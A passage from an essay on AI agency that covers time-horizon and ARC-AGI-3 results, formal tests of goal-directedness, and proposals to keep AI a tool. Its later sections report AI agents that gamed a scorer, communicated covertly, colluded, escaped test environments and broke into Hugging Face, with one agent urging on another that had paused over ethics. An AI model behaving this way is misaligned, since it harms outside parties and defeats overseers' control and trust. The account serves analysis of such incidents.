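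METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the newest models' horizons can't be measured exactly.

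The horizon is easy to misread because it compares how a model performs with how long people take. A model with a horizon of 16 hours may finish in minutes a task that takes a person 16 hours, and it cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two working days. Vallor's question about what counts as a task applies here, because METR needs tasks that it can score, and much human work, such as comforting a patient, cannot be scored this way.

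The human baseline also depends on which people METR times. In the original 2025 study, Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. If METR had timed only people who already knew the code, its estimates of the tasks' length, and therefore of the models' horizons, would have been shorter.

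Comparing people and models by time horizon is not a category error, because the measure depends only on how long people took and whether the model's result was correct. Bennett and Hacker could accept every figure, just as they accept that a slide rule gives the right answer. But because the figures cover only time and correctness, they can't show that a model understands its work or has a mind like a person's.

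### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, tests the ability to cope with something new, which is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence. It consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning. Humans can solve all the games, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with them.

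When the test was released, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone who argued in the spring that machines score low on unfamiliar puzzles would now need different evidence.

Astra's two scores came from the same model on the same day. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same whichever company made the model, so the foundation regards that as the score to compare with other models' scores. It scored 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it uses to compute its next move. Managing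 context matters in a long game because the record of earlier moves keeps growing.

The higher score is legitimate, since people also do better at long puzzles when they can take notes. But a score belongs to the whole system that took the test. Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease, would do badly on a memory test without his notebook and well with it. Bennett and Hacker's point that the aeroplane flies and not its engines is useful here, even to people who reject their conclusion about computers. For Astra, 62.7% may be the better answer for someone comparing models, and 99.9% for someone who wants to know what the model can do with the best available software.

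Neither score shows that Astra is as intelligent as a person overall. The test covers small games with definite ways to win, and a system could match people at these while being much worse or much better at other things. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, but the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that the model has general intelligence. The scores also don't show whether Astra experiences anything when it plays. They do show that it can work out what counts as winning without being told, but the people who ran the test decided that it should try to win, so how well it plays doesn't settle whether it has a goal of its own.

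## Tests that tell an agent from a device

Whether a machine has a goal depends on what having a goal requires, and philosophers' answers range from very demanding to very lenient. Since 2018, AI researchers have turned some of the more lenient answers into formulas and experiments that people can apply to a mouse in a maze, a thermostat or a language model.

### Intentions and the intentional stance

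On the standard philosophical account, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and it acts intentionally when its beliefs and desires cause what it does. Donald Davidson gave this account its best-known form in 1963. In his example, a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will provide it. He also alerts a prowler outside, whom he knows nothing about. He turns on the light intentionally, but he alerts the prowler unintentionally because he had no desire to do so.

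The beliefs and desires must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire caused the fall, yet he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about what the right way is. Anyone who applies the standard account to a machine therefore has to find states inside it that work as beliefs and desires, and show that they cause its behaviour in the right way.

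Daniel Dennett's test is much less demanding. He pointed out that people can predict a chess computer in three ways. They can calculate what its circuits will do (the physical stance), work out what its program should do (the design stance), or ask what a player who knew the rules and wanted to win would do (the intentional stance). The intentional stance treats a system as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. Dennett calls anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" an intentional system by definition (quoted in List, 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). On this view, there is no further question about whether the computer really wants to win.

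Dennett's critics complain that this makes agency a matter of opinion. He replied that people can choose which stance to take, but whether its predictions come true doesn't depend on their opinion. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground predicts that it will go down, but not that it will follow a parabola. Newton's laws predict both, so attributing a desire to the stone adds nothing to the prediction.

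Dennett has more trouble answering a case that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, a machine that converses by looking up a stored reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. From the outside, it would seem to be a clever speaker with opinions and aims. The list would be far too long for anyone to build the machine, but the case shows where the two accounts differ. Dennett's account depends on how well predictions of the system's behavior work, while the standard account depends on what happens inside the system.

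### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. (Legg also proposed the formula for intelligence with Hutter.) An observer records what a system does and compares two kinds of description. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent does what leads to some goal. If the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, probability theory gives:

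P(agent) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

Here *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the system's observed moves under the goal descriptions taken together, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the corresponding probability under the rules. The better description is the one that makes those moves more probable.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The four possible goals are each to reach a different balloon. A rule can depend only on the triangle's situation, which is the combination of what is in front of it and its last move. An example is "if you last moved up and there is a wall ahead, go left".

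To calculate *M*<sub>g</sub>, the observer works out the best move towards a balloon at every step and allows for mistakes at an unknown rate. If there is always a single best move, and the triangle makes it *k* times in *T* moves, that goal gives the moves a probability of:

(1/3)<sup>*T*−*k*</sup> × 1 / [(*T* + 1) × *C*(*T*, *k*)]

The 1/3 is there because a mistake could be any of the three other moves, and *C*(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* moves out of *T*. *M*<sub>g</sub> is the average over the four goals. For *M*<sub>d</sub>, the observer doesn't know the rule at first, so the first move in any situation gets a probability of 1/4. If the triangle keeps making the same move in that situation, the later moves get 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. *M*<sub>d</sub> is the product of these probabilities.

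Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each the single best one for reaching the magenta balloon. Under that goal, the ten moves together have a probability of 1/11, so *M*<sub>g</sub> is at least 1/44, or about 0.023, even if the other goals contribute nothing. Suppose the moves also fall into five situations, each met twice with the same response. Each situation contributes 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10, so *M*<sub>d</sub> is 1/100,000. P(agent) is then above 0.999. The triangle also followed a consistent rule, but the observer had little chance to learn it from ten moves, whereas the goal predicted all of them.

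Now suppose the triangle meets only two situations, five times each, and always responds to each in the same way. Each situation contributes a factor of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 = 1/56, so *M*<sub>d</sub> is 1/3,136, or about 0.0003. If only five of the ten moves are best for any one balloon, each goal gives the ten moves a probability of 1/243 × 1/(11 × 252), and *M*<sub>g</sub> is about 0.0000015. P(agent) falls to about 0.005.

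The results for the paper's longer runs mostly match intuition. A triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon came out as an agent, as did one that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. Triangles that ran in circles or turned whenever they met a wall came out as devices. But a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps also came out as a device, with a probability of 92%, although it followed no rule. The formula allows only these two descriptions, and both fitted that triangle badly.

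The result also depends on which goals the observer considered. One triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. It looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change their goals. A triangle seeking dark corners might also look like a device, since no balloon would explain its route.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would change the price if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock to criticise Orseau and colleagues' calculation, which is based only on what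 a system actually did, since the rock does just what something trying to block the pipe would do.

Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can try to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it intends only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3.

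An experimenter could put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Either change makes left the better choice. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left once it has learnt about the change, while one with a habit of turning right will keep turning right. The mouse needs many trials under the new conditions, because otherwise the experiment would only test whether it could guess them.

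The same method can separate a system's aims from its side effects. If the mouse leaves tracks in the frost, the experimenter can make them vanish at once. If the mouse then behaves as before, the tracks were a side effect.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But designers who had known about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent. They reason similarly about programs trained by reinforcement learning. Such a program generally won't adapt once training ends and its parameters are fixed, but the training process would have produced a different program if actions had led to different outcomes.

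Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. For the thermostat, that source was people, as the instrument view would predict. For the trained program, it was an algorithm that people started, which could have found behaviour none of them had in mind.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A system can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities to reach a given goal:

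goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choices)

A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it uses its abilities fully. Suppose two models each have to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, and random choices give an average height of 15 cm. Model A could reach 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, but it reaches only 16.5 cm, so it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. Model B is bad at measuring and could reach only 16 cm. It does reach that height, so it scores 1, even though its tower is shorter.

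The researchers gave this task to language models in a simulated world of blocks. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, so it needed several readings to be accurate. To estimate how well a model could do the task, the researchers also asked it to report the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of which tower it would have built with errors of that size.

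Most of the eight Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of 1 on this task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level it was capable of.

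The models ranked in roughly the same order on other tasks, such as building two towers of equal height while the program sometimes replaced their moves with random ones. The order also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. The score may therefore measure a fairly stable trait, although all the evidence comes from one block-building environment.

A low score does not necessarily mean that a model is a weak agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to be brief and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring every block ten times. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model that strongly pursued some other goal could score close to 0.

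All eight models are now old. The researchers left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, because these often invented the program's replies. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a somewhat newer model that does reason first, OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model had to reach a goal square on grids it could see in full. About 97% of its moves were the best available on the smallest grids, and about 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, as you would expect if the goal guided the moves.

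When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learnt from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, training gave it a tendency that the user hadn't asked for and the task didn't require, though this tendency was much weaker than its tendency to reach the goal square.

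The researchers also trained a small network to predict what was in each square of the grid from the language model's internal activity alone, and it was right about 70% of the time. The resulting map was blurry, but it usually put the goal within two squares of the right place. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on this map. This suggests that many errors came from a poor picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal, though chance must account for some of the matches, since there are only four possible moves. The researchers also could not establish that the map guides the model's behaviour, because changing the internal activity affected its moves only when they changed every layer at once.

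### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

All these tests require somebody to decide in advance what the system is and which goals it might have. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this is unavoidable. They adapt four conditions from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on choices the observer makes, which they call a reference frame.

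When a person holds a stick, an observer can draw the system's boundary around the person alone or around both. Otto and his notebook raise the same problem, as do GPT-6 Astra and its harness. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, unless the observer has some reason to exclude such goals. A fixed rule can count as adaptive because its output changes with its input, or as not adaptive because it always gives the same output for the same input.

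McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. In their framework, every system behaves as an ideally rational agent would with some combination of goal and beliefs. The goal may be trivial, such as one that the system achieves whatever it does. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), which contains the proofs, they question whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents by asking if a goal fits their behaviour. They are right that a fitting goal doesn't by itself prove that a system is an agent. Orseau and colleagues' formula still relies on the observer to list the possible goals, but it partly avoids this problem because the observer lists them beforehand and a goal has to predict the behaviour better than a rule does.

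Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take the most sceptical position in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse's run to a piece of cheese fits the goal of getting that piece, any cheese or any food, and also the goal of keeping the cheese from other mice. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one wandering about.

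Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learnt. The program did no better than guessing. This is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were tiny and the data artificial. Arghal and colleagues did find the rough position of a goal square inside a much larger model, but a model can represent where the square is without aiming for it.

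These arguments show that whether something counts as an agent depends on the frame of reference, but not that any answer is as good as another. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that people could choose frames by how well they help to predict and explain.

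A person's behavior, like the mouse's, often fits many possible goals. A court can establish that a thief wanted the money without knowing whether he wanted it for rent or a holiday. An experimenter can narrow down the mouse's goal by replacing the cheese with bread, or by making sure no other mouse could get the cheese.

List resists the sceptics in another way, by treating successful prediction from the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as its definition, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Physicists similarly believe in gravity because it explains so much, without concluding that it exists only in their explanations. On his view, agency is real, but a test for it can be wrong, just as someone can still hold a driving licence after forgetting how to drive.

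### Degrees, bodies and tools

Some of the disagreement disappears if agency isn't a single property. In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung proposed describing each system by an agency profile with five dimensions: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how much it can affect the world directly, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. A chess program is strongly goal-directed and plans many moves ahead, but it affects only the board. A profile doesn't determine how much of each quality makes something an agent, but it shows where Harari and Margaryan disagree, since Harari emphasises autonomy and Margaryan emphasises acting for reasons.

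Barandiaran and his co-authors argued in 2009 that an agent has to keep itself in existence through its own activity, and that its goals come from that need. None of the formal tests measures this. A bacterium that swims towards sugar will die if it keeps failing to find any, so finding sugar matters to it. The temperature of a room doesn't matter to a thermostat in this way, because the thermostat lasts just as long in a cold room as in a warm one. In 2024 Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied this standard to ChatGPT, which they compared to a library that talks. They concluded that it isn't an autonomous agent, because it neither produces itself nor generates its own goals.

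ChatGPT's lack of needs is a good reason to doubt that anything matters to it, but it doesn't show that such a system can't pursue a goal effectively. A chess program has no needs either, and it will still beat nearly everyone who plays it. People also pursue goals that have nothing to do with staying alive, and a hunger striker may even die pursuing his.

A different objection is that calling AI an agent may be possible but unhelpful. In *An Agent or a Tool?*, a 2025 article in *Contemporary Aesthetics*, Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. At first its pictures often surprise her, but over time she learns which instructions produce which results. Visitors who see the robot at work think it made the picture, but the painter knows that she made it, using the robot as her brush. Holtgrave argues that when a human agent can account for the result, people see a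 second agent only because they don't know how to use the machine. Similarly, if a toaster burned his hair, he would blame his own misuse of it rather than attribute an intention to the toaster.

The argument works well for the painter, who has an intention for the whole picture and corrects whatever differs from it. Holtgrave is also right that chance, such as a throw of dice, does not introduce another agent. But knowing how to get results from something doesn't make it a tool. An experienced editor may know what each of her reporters will write, but the reporters are still agents.

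A description of a system's goals can still be useful when we know more about how the system works. Orseau and colleagues point to the network in AlphaGo that proposes moves. Even an engineer with a complete list of its parameters would find "it wants to win" a far shorter description of what it does. List makes the same point about people, since nobody explains a person's vote by describing which neurons fired.

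### A thermostat, a recommender and a language model

The tests give different results for the same system. In the table, the recommender is the news app that Ana, the nurse, reads every morning. Where nobody has run a test, the entry is the result that the test's logic suggests.

| **Test** | **Thermostat** | **News recommender** | **Language model** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account: do beliefs and desires cause what it does? | No | Probably not | Disputed |
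| Dennett: does treating it as rational help to predict it? | Barely | To some extent | Often |
| Orseau and colleagues: does a goal predict it better than a rule? | About equally well | Depends on the goals considered | Depends on the task |
| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its actions had other effects? | Only together with its designers | Only together with its retraining | Possibly, if it can read about the change |
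| Everitt and colleagues: does it use its abilities fully? | Yes, trivially | Not measured | Mostly not, in models from 2025 or earlier |
| Barandiaran: do its goals come from its own needs? | No | No | No |

Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that anyone could usefully treat as having beliefs and desires. Describing its goal ("keep the room near 20 degrees") is about as simple as describing its mechanism ("switch the heating on below 20 degrees"), so neither description is clearly better. The thermostat also gets the highest possible score on a measure of goal-directedness, because it has one ability and always uses it. A high score therefore doesn't make something much of an agent.

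Kenton and colleagues' test is the most informative for the recommender. Between updates, the app's model would go on recommending the same kinds of articles even if they had started to drive readers away. The system as a whole, including retraining, adapts to what people tap. The test can also show whether the system is directed at changing Ana's tastes or only happens to change them. In the ten-week example, a company that kept whatever earned the most clicks ended up recommending outrage. If Ana could never have acquired a taste for outrage, the same company would have ended up recommending varied articles, so its selection process is directed at the change in her tastes.

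Applying the standard account to a language model raises a dispute over whether the model has beliefs. Critics say it has none, because it may contradict itself when someone rewords a question. In a paper that List discusses, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply that accurate internal representations of the world would help a model predict text, so training might produce states that work as beliefs. List agrees with them that this is largely a question for experiments. The map inside GPT-OSS-20B is a small piece of evidence for such states, though it would be stronger if the researchers had shown that the map guides the model's moves.

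A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training could still pass Kenton and colleagues' test, because it also responds to the text it is given, which can include information that its actions now have different effects. In the grid world, a researcher could reverse the controls, so that "left" moves the model right, and let it see the results. If it learnt to reverse its moves, it would pass. An AI agent that reads an error message and tries another command is doing something similar.

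Passing would show that the model directs its moves at the goal square, but the researchers chose that goal. The useless key is more interesting because nobody asked the model to collect it. Reversing the controls could help show whether the model moves towards the key out of habit or because reaching it is a goal. A model with a habit of making certain moves when a key is in sight would now move away from it, whereas a model aiming for the key would find a new way to reach it.

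## How a language model becomes a system that acts

A model that picks up a key it doesn't need in a simulated grid does no harm, but the same kind of tendency matters more once software connects a model to bank cards, email accounts and other companies' computers. The model still only computes tokens, one at a time, and the software turns some of them into actions.

### Booking a trip

Suppose Ana, the nurse with the job offer, wants to see the city before she decides. She asks an AI agent to book a train and a hotel for next weekend and spend no more than €300. The surrounding program gives the model her request, the developer's instructions and a list of commands it can use, such as reading her calendar, searching the web and paying with her card. The table shows the commands the model writes and the results it receives as text.

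| **What the model's command does** | **What comes back** | **Goal that Ana didn't state** |
|---|---|---|
| Reads her calendar | She works until 8 pm on Friday and from 7 am on Monday | Get her home by Sunday night |
| Searches for hotels | A room near the station costs €190, and the site requires an account | Open an account |
| Searches for trains | A return ticket costs €140, or €90 without refunds | Save €50 to stay under the limit |
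| Opens the account and tries to pay for the room | The site rejects her card | Find another way to book |
| Books the room on a second site and buys the €90 ticket | Both sites confirm | None, so the model writes a summary and the loop ends |

Some of these goals follow from the request, since Ana can't keep her job and also be away on Monday morning. But the request didn't require a nonrefundable ticket. The model could have kept the refundable ticket and looked for a cheaper room, but Ana hadn't said how much she cared about being able to cancel, so its training in effect determined the choice. She also never mentioned that she wanted to find out what living in the city would be like, and a room near the hospital might have been better for that.

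When a step fails, as with the rejected card, a chatbot leaves the user to deal with it, whereas the loop gives an AI agent the error message as text so that it can try something else. This matters because small risks add up. If a task has ten steps, each step works 95% of the time, and any failure is final, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). Developers therefore have good reason to train models to keep trying, but this training does not necessarily teach them when to stop.

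Ferreira (2026) notes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that most AI agents still wait for a trigger, such as a request or a schedule, before they start. Ferreira, who works for Wyrde AI, calls an agent delegated if it acts for someone under a mandate that person can revoke, and autonomous if nobody holds such a mandate. Ana's agent is delegated. With a standing mandate, it might notice by itself that her train had been cancelled and book another. The paper reports no experiments. A mandate determines what a system is allowed to do but doesn't ensure that the system complies.

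The surrounding program could also ask Ana to approve every purchase. The model would then only propose bookings, although its parameters would be the same. Whether a language model informs or acts therefore depends partly on software that developers can change quickly.

### Proposals to keep AI a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers could avoid much of the danger of advanced AI by building systems that only provide information. His example was Google Maps, which displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. In his terms, a tool calculates which action would score best on some measure and explains the result, including the alternatives and likely consequences. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

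Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned about advanced AI, replied to Karnofsky's proposal that explaining a plan is harder than it sounds. A route is easy to check, but a plan to restructure a hospital has thousands of consequences, and the system has to select which ones to mention. To do this well, it needs information about what its users care about, which is much of the information it would need to act well. A system that only informs can also still change what people want, so the proposal does little to answer the objection from influence.

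In 2019, K. Eric Drexler suggested that AI could instead develop as a collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and programming, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. He thought that together the services could do whatever one general agent could do, without any single system pursuing a long-term goal in the world. He argued that developers could prevent the services from colluding, for instance by making them different from one another and giving them few chances to develop cooperation.

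In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities instead of a single confident answer. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* supports the idea because such a system could speed up research while leaving decisions to people. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guard that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This use assumes that other developers will keep building agents.

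A system that only answers questions is also easy to turn into one that acts. Someone can ask it what a skilled travel agent would do next, run the answer as a command, and repeat. Developers did much the same with language models, which began as predictors of text. Bengio's proposal therefore depends both on how people train the system and on what they build around it.

### Ober, Tasioulas and Illich

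Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas give a reason besides danger for building AI as tools. In a 2024 paper on AI ethics and Aristotle, they argue that people live well partly by using their own capacities to reason and to live with others. They want AI to consist of intelligent tools that help people do this, rather than substitutes that do it for them. Aristotle imagined shuttles that could weave by themselves, and thought that masters would then need no slaves.

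On this view, an AI agent that made all of Ana's decisions would leave her worse off even if every decision were good. But the argument applies much better to choosing a career than to booking a train. If the agent saves Ana an afternoon on travel websites and she spends that time with her family, the agent has helped her live well in the way Ober and Tasioulas want. Their argument is a reason to limit which decisions people hand over to agents, and only indirectly a reason against building them.

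*The economic alignment problem* draws on the social critic Ivan Illich, who wrote in 1973 about "convivial" tools, which increase people's independence and stay under their control. He contrasted them with "industrial" tools, which make people dependent. Illich was especially worried about radical monopolies, in which a technology becomes so dominant that people who don't use it can no longer take part in ordinary life. His main example was the car. *The economic alignment problem* argues that AI can be convivial as a tool, but not when it takes an agentic form that reduces human autonomy.

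Illich's distinction doesn't match the one between tools and agents very well, because a car can be a radical monopoly without having goals. A chatbot that only informs could become one too if employers and landlords expected everyone to use chatbots. But Ana's booking agent might leave her quite free if she could still easily book a trip herself. Illich's idea is more useful for judging whether a user can stop using something and carry on as before, which is a condition for being a tool under the instrument view.

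### Whether systems that act win out

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people who want AI to remain a tool will lose to competitors who don't. His first reason was that a system is slower when a person has to approve each step, so a company can gain by removing that person. His second was that acting makes a system better at thinking, because a system that acts can choose what data to collect, what to compute and what to try next.

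The history of software for programmers supports him. When GitHub Copilot went on sale in 2022, it suggested the next few lines of code. In 2025 GitHub added a mode in which Copilot takes on a task, edits files, runs tests and tries again if they fail. OpenAI and Anthropic also began to sell AI agents that year. His second reason has held up even for systems that people use only for information. A chatbot that researches a difficult question may run dozens of searches, using the results of each to choose the next. It needs this loop to answer well, even though it changes nothing outside the conversation.

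Competition has made systems that act common, but it hasn't displaced tools that inform. Biologists still run the experiments when they use AlphaFold, and doctors still perform the examination when they use the colonoscopy software. Much of what people asked ChatGPT for in Chatterji and colleagues' study was information or advice. Tools seem to last where people want the answer for its own sake, or where a mistake is serious and a professional is responsible for it.

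Branwen's argument also assumes that competition continues. *The economic alignment problem* proposes to weaken competition by turning the leading laboratories into not-for-profit organisations or by creating an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. This would answer Branwen's argument if governments did it, but the paper doesn't show how they could get rival companies and countries to agree.

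### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking ability with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. Each agent had to break into a specified program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, adds that the instructions ruled out any other route.

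Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's creators estimate that nobody could break into 30 to 40% of the programs in the specified way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a single unreleased OpenAI research model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a summary of the full report.

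Early reports took the agents to be looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had helped to investigate, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later account is more surprising. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. But from a paper about the test, they had concluded that the scorer would also check how they got it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. (Words such as "concluded" describe only the reasoning that the agents wrote down.)

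OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but METR's account explains more of what happened. Many agents carried on for days after they had the right answer, and many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But the agents had misunderstood the test. OpenAI's version of it did not check how they got the answer, so they gained nothing by breaking into another company.

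The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Others refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Some agents stopped working on their own tasks, or ran experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the other agents.

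This evidence has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only a short period. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. One of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although METR says this did not affect its main conclusions unless the report notes otherwise.

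Similar behaviour has occurred elsewhere on a smaller scale. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already found that AI systems cheated on METR's tests while aware that users did not want them to. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

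### A faulty instrument or an agent

A defender of the instrument view can say that OpenAI built a machine to get high scores and that it tried to get them. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that AI systems have no agency because people set their "intentions" from outside. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers adjust it, as they would any tool. He adds that calling such systems agents draws attention away from the organisations that build and use them.

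OpenAI's findings about training fit this interpretation. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and scoring code, and OpenAI reports that the training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication also became more common, and OpenAI believes this grew out of training agents to work in teams. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* points out that people can impose different ends on different levels of the same artefact, which helps to explain the conflict here. OpenAI's staff wanted to measure the agents' abilities, and the instructions specified one route, but training had rewarded the agents for getting a high score by other routes.

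Something that responds to a bad incentive can still be an agent, however. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid people for each rat's tail they handed in, and some people began to breed rats. The officials had specified their reward badly, but the breeders were still agents. Likewise, the score could explain what OpenAI's agents did without settling whether they were agents or only instruments.

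The mistake about the scorer is good evidence that the systems were agents in at least a modest sense. The correct answer was enough to pass, and many agents already had it. Their actions make sense only if they had the goal of passing the test and a false belief about what passing required. On the standard philosophical account, explaining an action means citing a goal and a belief. Rehak, who wrote before the incident, argues that AI systems can't manipulate anyone strategically because they have no model of another mind. But the agents had a detailed, though wrong, model of what the scorer would check. Rehak also attributes unexpected behaviour in digital systems to complex randomness or error, but neither can explain how hundreds of agents worked towards the same end for days.

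But Rehak requires more of an agent than this, including a conscious decision and responsibility for the result, and nothing in the transcripts shows that the systems had either. Having a modest kind of agency also doesn't mean that the systems' goal was their own. OpenAI did not want agents that would break into another company to pass a test, but its training made passing tests their goal. Helping other agents even when this set back the helper's own task is a better candidate for a goal that nobody set, because it lowered the helper's chance of a good score, though it may be left over from training in teams.

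### What evidence would separate the two readings

Researchers could repeat the test with agents that have convincing evidence that the scorer accepts any correct answer. If the agents submitted their answers and stopped, the goal of passing the test would explain what they did. If they kept breaking into other systems, they would have to have another goal.

Testing whether the agents aim to help one another requires a different experiment. The researchers could send an agent requests for help after it had finished its own task, when it had nothing to gain. They could then change which kind of reply was useful, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment with the mouse. Only an agent that aimed to help, rather than one that replied out of habit, would switch to the kind of reply that had become useful.

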